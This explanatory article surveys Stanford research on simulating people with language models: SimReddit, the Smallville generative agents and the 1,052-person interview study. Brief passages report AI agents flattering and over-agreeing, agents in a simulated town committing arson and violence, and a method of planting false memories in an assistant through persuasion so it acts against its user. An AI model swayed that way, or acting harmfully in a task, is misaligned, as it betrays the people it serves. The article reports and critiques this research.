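# Michael Bernstein of Stanford and the simulation of human behavior with language models

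## Who is Michael Bernstein, and why did he begin simulating people?

Michael Bernstein is a professor of computer science at Stanford University and a Senior Fellow at its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). He works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design systems that suit them. Most of his research is about systems people use to interact with one another, such as social networks, discussion forums and online workplaces. Since 2022, he and his collaborators have also used AI to simulate people. They began with the members of planned online forums, then simulated the 25 residents of a virtual town called Smallville, and later 1,052 real people.

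Bernstein earned a bachelor's degree in symbolic systems at Stanford in 2006 and a doctorate in computer science at MIT in 2012, according to Stanford University's *Michael Bernstein*. His early work was on crowdsourcing, which splits a large job among many people online. According to his *Research Statement*, he and his colleagues wrote software that used crowds to help with word processing, and later software that assembled experts on demand into "flash teams" for product design or programming. He also studied what goes wrong on social media. His group found that one in twenty of the posts still up on popular platforms broke the platform's own rules, and that much antisocial content came from ordinary users rather than habitual trolls. If ordinary people behave badly in some forums and well in others, the design of a forum probably affects how they behave, and a designer would like to know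 that effect before launching it.

In the 2025–26 academic year Bernstein was on leave as a co-founder of Simile. The company builds AI stand-ins for consumers that businesses can survey, as Dina (2026) reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. Bernstein wrote on his home page that the leave would last until fall 2026, while Stanford University's *Computer Science* directory lists a partial leave ending on June 30. He has very probably returned. The 2026–27 course list in Stanford University's *Innovation and Organization* has an "M. Bernstein" teaching in the autumn and spring, and one of the autumn assistants, "B. Bullock", matches the name of a recent co-author of his.

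Joon Sung Park, Bernstein's former doctoral student and now Simile's chief executive, deserves much of the credit for the simulations. He began working on them around 2020, according to Turing Post, and is first author of all three main papers. In computer science, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work. Bernstein and Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who also advised Park, are the senior authors.

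### From written rules to language models

Bernstein wants simulations because every social system depends on a guess about how people will behave. A social network adds a feature and expects less misinformation to spread, or a legislature passes a law and expects small businesses to invest more. A simulation lets someone explore what a change might do before it affects real people.

The method is decades old. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2024), reporting on a talk by Bernstein, traced it to the economist Thomas Schelling. In Schelling's best-known model, households sit on a grid, and each one moves if too few of its neighbors belong to its own group. The neighborhoods separate sharply, even when every household would have accepted being in a local minority. The approach is limited because somebody has to write the rule by hand, and a simulated household can do nothing that the rule leaves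 out, such as take offense or talk a neighbor into staying. In the abstract of the MIT CSAIL talk *Generative Agents*, Bernstein argued that simulation had been in slow decline for a quarter of a century, partly because traditional models could not capture how complex and contingent human behavior is.

Language models offered a way to simulate people without writing rules for their behavior. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues or answers the text it is given, called the prompt. In *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in June 2020, to write an original social media post, and it produced one about the pros and cons of a career in web development. This required no rule for how people discuss careers, because the training text already contained many examples. The training text also contained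 a lot of abuse, which is a defect for most uses of a language model, but Park and colleagues wanted it because designers preparing for trolls need to see examples of their behavior.

### How SimReddit fills an empty forum

They set out to solve a problem familiar to anyone who has started an online community. A designer can ask a few friends to try it out, but friends tend to be polite, resemble each other, and seldom need the rules spelled out, so problems appear only later, when strangers join. Large platforms can test a change on some of their users, but this works mostly for minor changes and exposes people to an untried design, sometimes without their knowledge. A designer with no users can't run such a test, and because few people will join an empty forum, it never gets enough users to study.

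Park and colleagues proposed filling the forum with invented members and posts, a technique they named social simulacra. Their tool, SimReddit, does this for Reddit, a discussion site made up of more than 100,000 communities, or subreddits, each with its own stated goal and rules.

The designer starts by typing in a goal, any rules, and about ten personas. A persona is a name and a short description, such as "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer". SimReddit lists the ten personas in a prompt, and GPT-3 repeatedly extends the list until there are about 1,000. The new personas stay close to the theme of the old ones, so bird-watchers and hikers lead to campers and people who fish.

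SimReddit then generates the opening posts. For each one, it assembles a prompt that describes the chosen persona, states the community's rules and goal, and ends with the HTML tag that would introduce a headline on a forum. GPT-3's training text included many web pages, so it is most likely to continue with a suitable headline, and the closing tag marks where the post ends. The community's goal strongly affects the content. Given the same fan of the street artist Banksy, GPT-3 wrote about spotting an original in a London station when the forum was for modern art, and about why Banksy's work provokes debate when the forum was for politics.

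SimReddit adds replies one at a time. For each thread, it draws a probability, centered on 0.65, and adds each further reply with that probability, up to a limit of about eight. Half the time the reply comes from a new persona, and otherwise from someone already in the thread, though never from whoever posted last. The prompt for a reply also includes the conversation so far, and SimReddit cuts the oldest part when the prompt exceeds GPT-3's limit of roughly 8,000 characters.

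The designer can also use "WhatIf" to choose who replies to a comment, such as a troll, or to add a moderator's warning and see how the troll might respond. Another feature, "Multiverse", reruns a conversation or the whole community with the model's randomness turned up slightly, to show the designer several ways things could have gone.

Park and colleagues illustrate this with a support forum for people writing papers for UIST, a conference on user interfaces. A simulated doctoral student called Maya Smith posts that she feels stuck and doubts her research question. A simulated professor tells her that this is normal and that she should take a break. Then a troll replies, "You're just not cut out for this kind of research." The designer adds a rule that feedback must be encouraging and must address the writing rather than the writer, runs the simulation again, and finds far fewer such posts.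 In other runs, Maya's first reply comes from someone who also feels stuck, or from a hustler selling a coaching service.

The drop in trolling deserves some suspicion because SimReddit writes the rules into the description of each simulated member, as someone who shares comments that are "not trolling", rather than showing members the rules and letting them decide. It then repeats the rules in the code that introduces the comment. In one example, the rule "be kind" changed a comment by "a bully and a troll" from an insult to a mild remark about impressionist painters. Park and colleagues fairly describe the rules as nudges that simulated members sometimes ignore, but these nudges act on the character's personality, while a real rule acts only on what the person reads. The simulation can therefore help a designer notice that a rule is missing, but it gives much weaker evidence that adding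 the rule would work.

### Two tests

Park and colleagues first tested whether the generated conversations could pass for real ones. They chose 50 subreddits that had opened on or after GPT-3's release date, so that the model could not simply repeat its training data, and regenerated conversations for them. They recruited 200 people online, in four groups of 50. Each person looked through the real subreddit, then saw pairs of conversations, one real and one synthetic, and tried to pick the real one. Everyone did this 100 times.

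The judges who saw SimReddit's conversations were wrong 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A second group judged conversations that paid crowdworkers had written from the same goals and rules. They were wrong only 32% of the time, so SimReddit's imitations fooled people more often than the human ones did. The other two groups saw output from weakened versions of SimReddit. Removing the personas lowered the error rate to 33% or 34% (the paper prints both figures), and removing the community's goal and rules lowered it to 21%. The careful prompting evidently mattered, especially the description of what the community was for.

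Park and colleagues call 41% nearly chance, which slightly understates how well their judges did. With 50 judges and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of the average is about 1.4 points, so the nine-point gap from chance is not luck. People could tell the difference, though not very well. The crowdworkers did worse than the model, but they were outsiders who spent about ten minutes writing for the community.

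Some of the failures were easy to spot. One simulated member opened a thread by denying having shared an article on Facebook: "That wasn't me. I had been drugged." GPT-3's training text predated COVID-19. The model still produced a plausible exchange for a forum about COVID vaccines, in which one member talked another out of vaccination. But for a forum of "covidlonghaulers", people with lasting symptoms, it produced a post about an abnormal heart scan that never mentioned the disease.

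A larger limitation is that the judges saw one conversation at a time, so the test could not detect errors about the community as a whole. A simulator could produce a hundred convincing threads and still generate five times as many trolls as the real forum had, or miss the one quarrel that came to dominate it.

The second test was of SimReddit's usefulness. Sixteen people who had designed or moderated online communities each drafted a new subreddit, read SimReddit's version of it, revised the draft, and read a second version. They also tried a warning to a troll and saw three possible replies. Thirteen had found it daunting to imagine how a new community might succeed or fail, and three recalled setting their rules only in reaction to things going wrong, which one called "the dumpster fire".

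All sixteen designers said they learned something unexpected from the simulation, and fifteen changed their designs. One had planned a forum listing events in Pittsburgh and found simulated members looking for friends to go with, which seemed a better idea. Another, whose forum was for international affairs, read a post about Russian troops in Ukraine and realized that a rule against misinformation would not keep out organized trolls. A third, designing a forum on machine learning, used the troll's three answers to set a scale of penalties: leniency for an apology, a temporary ban for defiance and a permanent ban for contempt. Designers who belonged to ethnic or religious minorities, and some who did not, used the output to write rules against harassing particular groups.

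These are good signs for a design tool. Fourteen designers found the output generally realistic, though fifteen also pointed to things that real people would be unlikely to write. But the study had no comparison group. Anyone who spends an hour reviewing a draft with an attentive interviewer may well find something to change, and a checklist of common problems might have prompted many of the same revisions. Park and colleagues suspect that simulated posts jog the memory better than a checklist would, though they did not test this. Ten designers were pleased with how their changes affected the second simulation, but its simulated members had the new rules written into them. None of the forums were launched as part of the study, so we don't know whether the revised designs were better for real people.

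### Possible behavior, not predicted behavior

Park and colleagues concede that social simulacra will never be able to predict how a particular community will turn out, however powerful the underlying model becomes, because social systems are too complex and unpredictable. They aim to show a designer what could happen. They compare the technique to other early prototypes, which need to resemble the finished product only in the respect the designer is asking about. For example, a block of wood can stand in for a handheld device when the designer wants to know how it sits in the hand.

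The position is sensible, but the comparison has a limit. A designer can see everything that a block of wood lacks, but can't see the troubles that a model failed to generate in a simulated forum, and may come away more confident for having dealt with the ones it did. Park and colleagues raise this danger, and answer that GPT-3's training text probably covers a wider range of behavior than any small group of testers would. That is plausible, but their experiments measured how convincing the conversations were, not how much of the range they covered. The question was still open three years later, when *Position* (2025), a paper that Bernstein wrote with Jacy Reese Anthis and others in defense of such simulations, listed generic and stereotyped output among the main problems left to solve.

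Claiming so little is also a weakness, because it makes the claim very hard to refute. If the simulated forum fills up with trolls and the real one does not, the simulation was not wrong, since it only showed a possibility. A designer also can't tell from the output which possible troubles are likely enough to plan for. Park and colleagues leave that judgment to the designer's own experience.

The output may also leave out some groups more than others. Women and members of minorities often fall silent in hostile online spaces, and a model trained on text from those spaces may reproduce that silence, which could lead a designer to overlook the people the rules ought to protect. Park and colleagues tried to counter this by starting from a broad range of personas, and they insist that simulating members should not replace talking to real ones.

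## How do generative agents work, and what did the Smallville experiment show?

SimReddit's invented members have no past beyond a short description and the thread they are replying to. A character who lives in a town for several days needs more, because it has to know whom it met yesterday and what it promised them. In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) built 25 such characters for Smallville, a town with houses, a college, a café, a pharmacy and a park. Each character is a generative agent, which means that a language model produces its behavior from a stored record of its experience. Words such as "remember" and "decide" are shorthand here for what the program does.

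The model was GPT-3.5, now obsolete, which could read only a few thousand words at once. That limit shaped the design, as did the bland answers that came from summarizing all of an agent's memories. When the researchers summarized everything that had happened to Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, and asked what she was passionate about, she talked about collaboration and cleanliness. When they supplied only the relevant memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning a Valentine's Day party.

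### The memory stream and the retrieval score

Each agent begins with a paragraph about its job, character and acquaintances. The program splits the paragraph into phrases and stores each one as a memory in a time-stamped list called the memory stream. It then adds a sentence to the list for everything the agent does or sees nearby, such as "The refrigerator is empty."

Whenever the agent has to act or speak, the program scores every memory and puts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt, as many as will fit. The score has three parts:

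- Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. A memory that keeps proving useful therefore stays fresh, however old the event.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the memory is first stored. The prompt offers brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a breakup as an example of a 10.
- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is near 1 when the texts are about similar things.

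The program rescales each part so that the lowest value among the agent's memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and then adds them with equal weight:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Here is an invented example. Somebody asks an agent, "Who is coming to the party?", and the agent has only three memories.

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled recency | Rescaled importance | Rescaled relevance | Score |
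|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asking a crush out | 20 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| B: cleaning a room | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| C: hearing about the party | 5 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 2.11 |

C wins, although A is more important and more relevant. Before rescaling, the recency values are nearly the same, at 0.905 for A, 0.995 for B and 0.975 for C. Rescaling stretches the 0.09 gap between A and B to a full point, as large as the gap in importance between cleaning a room and asking out a crush. If the program rescaled only importance and relevance, A would win by 2.90 to 2.31.

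The ranking also depends on what else the agent remembers. Suppose we add a fourth memory with middling importance and relevance, which the program last retrieved 30 days ago. The recent memories now all count as fresh, and A outscores C by 2.91 to 2.31. Smallville ran for only two days, so its agents had no old memories, and small differences in recency always counted for a lot. In a longer simulation, they would count for less.

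Crude as it is, the formula has lasted. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most agent memories that work by retrieval still use it.

### Reflections, plans and conversations

A list of observations doesn't include the general conclusions an agent could draw from them. For example, Klaus Mueller, a student, often passes his dorm neighbor Wolfgang but hardly talks to him. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, Klaus picked Wolfgang only because Wolfgang appeared most often in his memories.

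Reflection is meant to fix this. The program adds up the importance ratings of recent events. When the sum passes 150, which happened two or three times a day, it gives the language model the agent's latest 100 records and asks for three questions those records could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question and asks the model for five conclusions, each with citations to the records that support it. The program saves the conclusions in the memory stream with pointers to those records, and later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus had concluded that he was devoted to his research and that a student called Maria Lopez was devoted to hers, so he chose Maria.

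Planning prevents a different failure, in which each action makes sense by itself but the sequence doesn't. If the program prompts the model for what Klaus should do at noon, at 12:30 and at 1:00, he eats lunch all three times. So the program first asks for a plan of the whole day in five to eight parts, then breaks those into hours, and the hours into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. An afternoon of composing for Eddy Lin, a music student, includes a snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05. These plans also go into the memory stream.

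At each step of the game, the program gives the model what the agent has just noticed, and the model decides whether the agent should continue with its plan or react. For example, when Eddy's father, John, sees him walking in the garden, the program retrieves John's memories about his son, including that Eddy walks when he is thinking about music. The model suggests that John ask how the composition is going, and the program rewrites John's plan from that moment. If two agents talk, the model writes one line at a time, using the conversation so far and the speaker's memories of the other agent.

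### Which answers did people find believable?

Park and colleagues measured believability, meaning how convincing people found the agents' behavior. They couldn't measure accuracy because agents such as John Lin have no real counterparts to compare them with. After two days of game time, the researchers interviewed the agents about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to surprises and their opinions of others. Each of 100 judges watched a replay of one agent's life, with access to its memory stream, and ranked five answers to each of five questions. One answer came from the full system, three came from versions with some kinds of memory switched off, and one came from a human crowdworker. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings using TrueSkill, a system for rating video game players.

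| Source of the answer | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No memory of any kind | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. All the versions were interviewed after the same two simulated days, which the full system had produced, and differed only in which memories they could use in the interview. The test therefore shows that each kind of memory helps an agent give a convincing interview, but not how the town would have turned out if the agents had lived without reflections or plans.

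Outscoring the crowdworkers does not show that an agent is more believable than a human being. One worker per agent watched the replay, looked through the memory stream and answered in character. The workers were not actors or novelists, and they had no personal stake in the character's life. The researchers checked only one answer from each worker for quality, and had to replace four of the 25 sets. They say they wanted a basic standard of competence, not the best a person could do.

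The reported effect size is more misleading. Park and colleagues put the gap between the full system and the version without memory at d = 8.16, or about eight standard deviations. The difference in height between men and women is about two. Normally, d is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual scores vary, but here the divisor comes from TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating. That uncertainty shrinks as more judges take part, so ten times as many judges with the same opinions would have produced a much larger d. The figure is also hard to reproduce, since the usual formula gives about 12.2 from the printed ratings. If the researchers used TrueSkill's default settings, as an average rating near 25 suggests, the full system still won clearly, since a judge would prefer it to the version without memory roughly nine times in ten and to the version without reflection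 about seven times in ten.

Believability has since become a common way to judge simulations, though it isn't always a suitable one. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed the field and found many studies that relied on it alone. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) reports that 22 of the 35 papers in that review used it as their main measure, and warns against treating a convincing agent as proof that the whole simulation is sound. For example, news can spread far too fast through a simulated town even when its agents are convincing.

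### Two days in Smallville

For the second test, Park and colleagues let all 25 agents interact for two game days. They gave Isabella the intention of throwing a Valentine's Day party, Sam Moore the intention of running for mayor, and Maria a crush on Klaus. At the start, no other agent knew about the party or the election.

By the end, 13 agents, including Isabella, knew about the party, and eight, including Sam, knew about his candidacy. The researchers found the conversation in which each of the others had heard the news, so none of them had made it up. The number of pairs of agents who knew of each other also rose, from about 50 to 222 out of a possible 300, which raised the network density from 0.167 to 0.74. Six of the agents' 453 answers about whom they knew were false.

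Isabella spent the day before the party inviting customers and decorating the café. Maria helped her, then invited Klaus. Five of the 12 agents who had heard about the party turned up. Three of the other seven, including a painter busy with an upcoming show, said they had conflicts. The remaining four said they were interested but had never planned to go, perhaps because the program did not retrieve the invitation when it wrote their plans for the day.

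This was impressive for 2023, because a traditional game would have needed a script for each guest, and here a single intention was enough. But the simulation was run only once, with one model, so we don't know how often the party would happen if the simulation were repeated. The run took several days and cost thousands of dollars. There was also no real village to compare it with, and in most places it would be remarkable for more than half of all possible pairs of residents to get acquainted in two days.

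A single run is a weak basis for conclusions about a society, because small choices in a prompt can greatly change the result. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They ran each version 30 times. With GPT-5.2, changing the description of a player from a paragraph to a bulleted list with the same meaning lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V3.2, changing the layout shifted cooperation by only about one point. The format of the agents' memories had little effect in the game, and how far back agents' memories reached had little effect in a separate simulation of a social network. Those results are mildly reassuring about the memory stream, but the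 paragraphs that introduce Smallville's residents could matter much more, and nobody tested different versions of them.

### How the agents went wrong

Some agents failed to retrieve what they knew. Rajiv, the painter, had heard about Sam's candidacy but said he hadn't been following the election. Tom Moreno retrieved the memory that he was going to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but not the memory that told him about the party, so he wasn't sure there was one.

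Agents rarely invented an experience outright, but they did embellish. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko said that her neighbor Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, a detail that evidently came from the language model's training data about the eighteenth-century economist of the same name.

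The agents also missed social rules that people take for granted. They walked into shops after closing time and into a one-person dorm bathroom while somebody was inside. Several began having lunch at the bar after they discovered it, though the researchers had intended it as an evening meeting place. A better description of each place would probably solve the bathroom problem, but the designer first has to notice that a rule is missing.

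The most common fault was that the agents were too nice. Mei Lin greeted her husband formally and told him that it was good talking to him "as always." Isabella accepted suggestions for a Shakespeare reading and a networking event at her party, though neither suited her, and eventually said that she was very interested in English literature. Park and colleagues suspect instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a language model follow requests helpfully. That makes sense, because training a model to be a good assistant also makes it worse at playing a skeptic or rival. The agents' niceness also casts some doubt on what the party showed, since invitations and gossip are likely to spread easily among agents who seldom refuse.

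Park and colleagues did not test whether someone could persuade an agent in conversation that an event had happened when it had not. The agent could then store the false account and act on it later. This is a nuisance in a game, but it could be more serious for an AI assistant that keeps notes about its user and talks to other people's assistants, because someone could use a false memory to make the assistant do something its user never asked for.

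### Do current models remember better?

Giving a model the entire record doesn't seem to be enough, even though current models can read far more text than GPT-3.5. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents with an active memory completed over 80% of a set of linked tasks spread over several sessions, while agents that relied on a long prompt completed about 45%. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate everyday life over long periods and found that models with the full history still overlooked relevant events and became repetitive, even with instructions not to. Their simulated people also finished long projects too quickly, because the model kept choosing favorable outcomes.

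This seems related to the niceness of Smallville's agents. Telling the model to consider setbacks did not fix it, but having it write several possible outcomes, from good to bad, and picking one at random helped. The resulting system also tracks each character's changing goals and knowledge. In a 60-day run, it repeated itself less than four simpler methods and produced more storylines that developed over time. That was again a single run, and a language model judged the storylines.

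Reflection has fared worse than retrieval. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write lessons from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it could already solve without any memory, and revise those lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only a little over half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19. When GPT-5.5, a more capable model, had full control of its own memory on a larger set of puzzles, its score rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%. Keeping the raw records worked about as well as distilling them into lessons, and sometimes better.

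Smallville's design avoids part of this trouble. Its agents keep their observations when they add reflections to the memory stream, and each reflection points to its evidence. But a wrong reflection also stays there and can shape what the agent does next. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how such a mistake can recur. A faulty lesson leads to a faulty action, and the agent later learns the same lesson again from the record of that action, which remains even if the original lesson is deleted. Isabella's interest in literature may have grown in a similar way, as each suggestion she accepted became another memory of planning literary events.

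Wang and colleagues tested a design that keeps the raw records, writes advice for each task, and discards the advice afterwards. It had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Their evidence that errors lead to further errors is weaker, since it consists of associations between earlier and later lessons. Both studies involve puzzles, shopping or household tasks, where a false belief usually lowers the score. In a simulated person, a few false beliefs might be realistic. For assistants, however, it is sensible to keep the original records and treat any summary as provisional.

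False memories also remain a danger with newer models. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models factual questions, then had a group of agents argue for a wrong answer. One agent proposed it, another supplied invented details, a third agreed, a fourth posed as an expert, and a fifth expressed doubts before giving in. GPT-5's error rate rose from 17.6% to 41.6%, and every other model also did worse. Warnings in the prompt and extra training reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Because the models were questioned during the same conversation, these figures measure persuasion more than lasting memory, but persuasion is the first step in planting a false memory.

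### From one small town to other agent societies

Giving agents memories and letting them interact does not reliably produce a society like Smallville. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network with about 2.6 million registered AI agents. The agents posted and replied a great deal, but their writing hardly changed in response to feedback or to the agents they talked to, and no lasting leaders emerged. The study relies on the site's claim that no humans were posting. Li and colleagues measured changes in what agents wrote, while Park and colleagues measured whether agents had heard a piece of news. Both results can be right, since news may spread easily among agents who otherwise have little effect on each other.

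A simulated society may not need elaborate memory either. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of cooperation under threat of death, uses a plain log of past actions, based on earlier evidence that such logs can support rich social behavior in simple settings.

The closest thing to a modern Smallville is probably *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), in which the company Emergence AI put ten agents in each of five towns for 15 days. Each agent had a record of events, a diary for reflections and a list of its relationships. Agents could vote on laws, and could die if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. The towns had the same rules against theft, violence and arson, but ran on different models.

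With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived and committed no crimes. With Grok 4.1 Fast, violence and arson spread, and all the agents were dead within four days. Gemini 3 Flash also kept all ten alive, though crime rose throughout. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, but they never organized themselves or cast a vote, and all of them died. The results come from one company's game, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. The detailed figures come from one run per town, although Akkil and colleagues say repeated runs went broadly the same way. Even so, the outcomes differed so much between models that it is hard to describe how "AI agents" behave in a society without naming the model.

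Even the peaceful town resembled Smallville in how readily its agents agreed. Of the 332 votes they cast on 58 proposals, 98% were in favor, which Akkil and colleagues class as rubber-stamping on their scale. In the fifth town, which mixed all four models, only three agents survived, and agents behaved differently from those running on the same model in the other towns. A developer who interviews an agent alone, or tests it only among copies of itself, could easily miss such a change.

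## How accurately can a language model stand in for a real person?

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 real Americans so they could check each simulated answer against the person's own. Nobody could do this for Smallville's residents, who were invented. The first version of the paper is known for a single figure, 85%. In November 2026 the researchers released a heavily revised version, which uses a newer model and reaches more cautious conclusions.

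### Two hours with an AI interviewer

A survey firm recruited the participants online, with quotas meant to match the US adult population. In the summer of 2024, each of them talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. They then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes and behavior, and filled in a 44-item personality inventory. They also took part in five experiments and played five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how to split $5 with a stranger. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The firm counted 1,458 people who finished the first round, and 1,052 of them finished the second. Those 1,052 were somewhat more educated and more Democratic than the country as a whole.

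The interviewer followed a slightly shortened script from the American Voices Project, a sociological study of life in the United States. The script starts with the story of the person's life, then covers work, family, health, race and politics. Because somebody else had written it, Park and colleagues could not tailor the questions to the tests. One program read the questions aloud, another transcribed the replies, and GPT-4o either moved on to the next question or generated a follow-up. If somebody mentioned growing up in New Hampshire and loving nature, the follow-up might be about a trail they remembered. The interviewer also kept short notes on each person, a simpler form of the reflections in Smallville.

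On average, the AI interviewer asked 82 follow-up questions and participants spoke about 6,500 words. In a pilot, its transcripts predicted General Social Survey answers as well as transcripts from human interviewers did, but the pilot had only 35 interviews, ten of them conducted by humans.

### From a transcript to a simulated person

The whole transcript fits in the prompt, so these simulations need no memory stream. In the revised version, the program gives Claude Opus 5.5 the transcript, up to four survey questions with their answer options, and an instruction to answer exactly as the person would. The model picks an option for each question, and the program compares that choice with the person's real answer.

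Park and colleagues also tested simulations that replaced the interview transcript with other information or added to it. Demographic simulation uses only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Persona simulation uses the person's one-paragraph description of themselves. Survey simulation uses the person's other answers to the GSS and the personality inventory, and combined simulation uses those answers and the interview.

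Some of the answers are in the interview transcripts. By Claude's count, 200 participants stated the answers to about 10% of the GSS questions in their interviews, and stated or implied the answers to 41%. For instance, someone who mentions having been on disability for 17 years implies that they have no supervisor at work. For political attitudes, only 26% of the answers were stated or implied. But interview simulation still beat demographic simulation by five points on questions that the transcript did not clearly answer, and Park and colleagues can't yet fully explain why.

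### What does 85% mean?

In the 2024 version, simulations based on interviews chose the participant's exact answer 68.85% of the time. When asked again two weeks later, participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time, which is called test-retest agreement. Dividing the first number by the second gives a normalized accuracy of 0.85.

The division is reasonable, since a simulation can't be expected to match answers that people themselves change. But the 85% should not be read as a score on a scale that starts at zero. Many GSS questions have one popular answer, so a program that knows nothing about anyone can do well by giving that answer every time. The revised version makes it possible to see how well. The last column below shows how much of the gap between that strategy and people's own consistency each method closes.

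| Source of the GSS answers (2026 version) | Exact matches | Divided by retest | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic simulation | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey simulation | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview simulation | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Combined simulation | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
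| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

So a simulation can reach a normalized accuracy of 75% without any information about the individual. Demographic simulation, the method most earlier studies used, barely improves on that. The combined simulation covers about two thirds of the distance from 75% to 100%, which is a real achievement, though less striking than "92% as accurate as the person" suggests.

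The fine-tuned model is Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open-weight model that the researchers trained further on participants' answers. It did best, but its training covered the same measures it then had to predict, an advantage the other simulations lacked.

Demographic simulation predicted people's scores on the five personality traits no more accurately than giving everybody the average personality, with an average error of 0.65 points on a five-point scale. Its correlation with people's real scores was 0.73, but that measure compares the five traits within each person. Most people share the same broad pattern, so a simulation can score well by reproducing it. Combined simulation captured some individual differences and cut the error to 0.47, compared with 0.30 when participants retook the test themselves.

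### What changed between the two versions

The scores in the two versions aren't directly comparable because the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, simplified the prompt, and dropped 27 GSS questions that were almost identical to interview questions, such as whether the person was born in the United States. On all 177 original questions, interview simulation now scores 72.4%, about 3.5 points more than in 2024. That gain is modest given how much language models improved in those two years, which suggests that a stronger model can't make up for what the interview leaves out.

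One of the main claims of the 2024 paper was that simulations built from interviews are more accurate than those built from surveys. In a test on 100 participants, simulations built from survey answers had a normalized accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.85 for those built from interviews. In the 2026 version, the two are tied. This is partly because the 2024 test was harder for the survey simulations: the researchers removed every survey answer in the same category as the question being predicted. In the main 2026 test, they remove only the questions being predicted, so the model may be given a person's view of premarital sex when it predicts their view of sex between teenagers.

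Scoring against first-round answers may overrate simulations built from surveys, perhaps because the same mood or misreading affected all of a person's answers in that sitting. When Park and colleagues scored the simulations against people's second-round answers, those built from interviews came out 0.85 points ahead. Interviews help more with background, work and religion, and surveys help more with attitudes, so the two sources complement each other.

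The interview may not need to last a full two hours. With a random 80% of the transcript removed, interview simulation still scored 67.1%. This doesn't quite show that a 24-minute interview would be enough, because excerpts from a long conversation cover more subjects than a short conversation could.

Richer information did not improve predictions of people's choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, demographic simulation was off by 0.27 on average, interview simulation by 0.28 and combined simulation by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between rounds, so better predictions were possible, but the interviews seldom indicated how a person would play. What people say about themselves also only imperfectly predicts what they do with money.

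The claim about fairness has weakened too. The 2024 abstract said the method reduced differences in accuracy across racial and ideological groups. In the revision, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups is 7.9 percentage points for demographic simulation and 5.2 for combined simulation, about the same as the gap in people's own consistency. Interview simulation alone, at 6.9 points, is not significantly better than demographic simulation, and its gap between racial groups is 1.8 points larger. Combined simulation also narrows the gaps by education and income, but widens the one by religious attendance.

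### Why accurate individuals can make an inaccurate population

Suppose that, given the information a model has, each of 100 people has a 70% chance of favoring a policy. The model's best guess for each person is "in favor." It will be right for about 70 of them, but the simulated poll will show unanimous support. A simulation can therefore predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent the group.

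Park and colleagues call such systematic differences distortions, and they measured eight. Three concern single questions: the average answer is off, the answers vary too little, and too many or too few simulated people choose each option. Another three concern how answers fit together: opinions are too closely related, too much of the variation runs along a single dimension, and views line up too neatly with ideology. The last two are exaggerated experimental effects and "hyper-rationality", which here means playing the economic games too much like someone trying to earn the most money.

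The answers from demographic simulation had only 70% of the spread of the real participants' answers, while those from combined simulation had 87%. The average correlation between a person's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 in demographic simulation and 0.38 in combined simulation. Anyone who relied on the simulated sample would overestimate how well ideology predicts Americans' attitudes.

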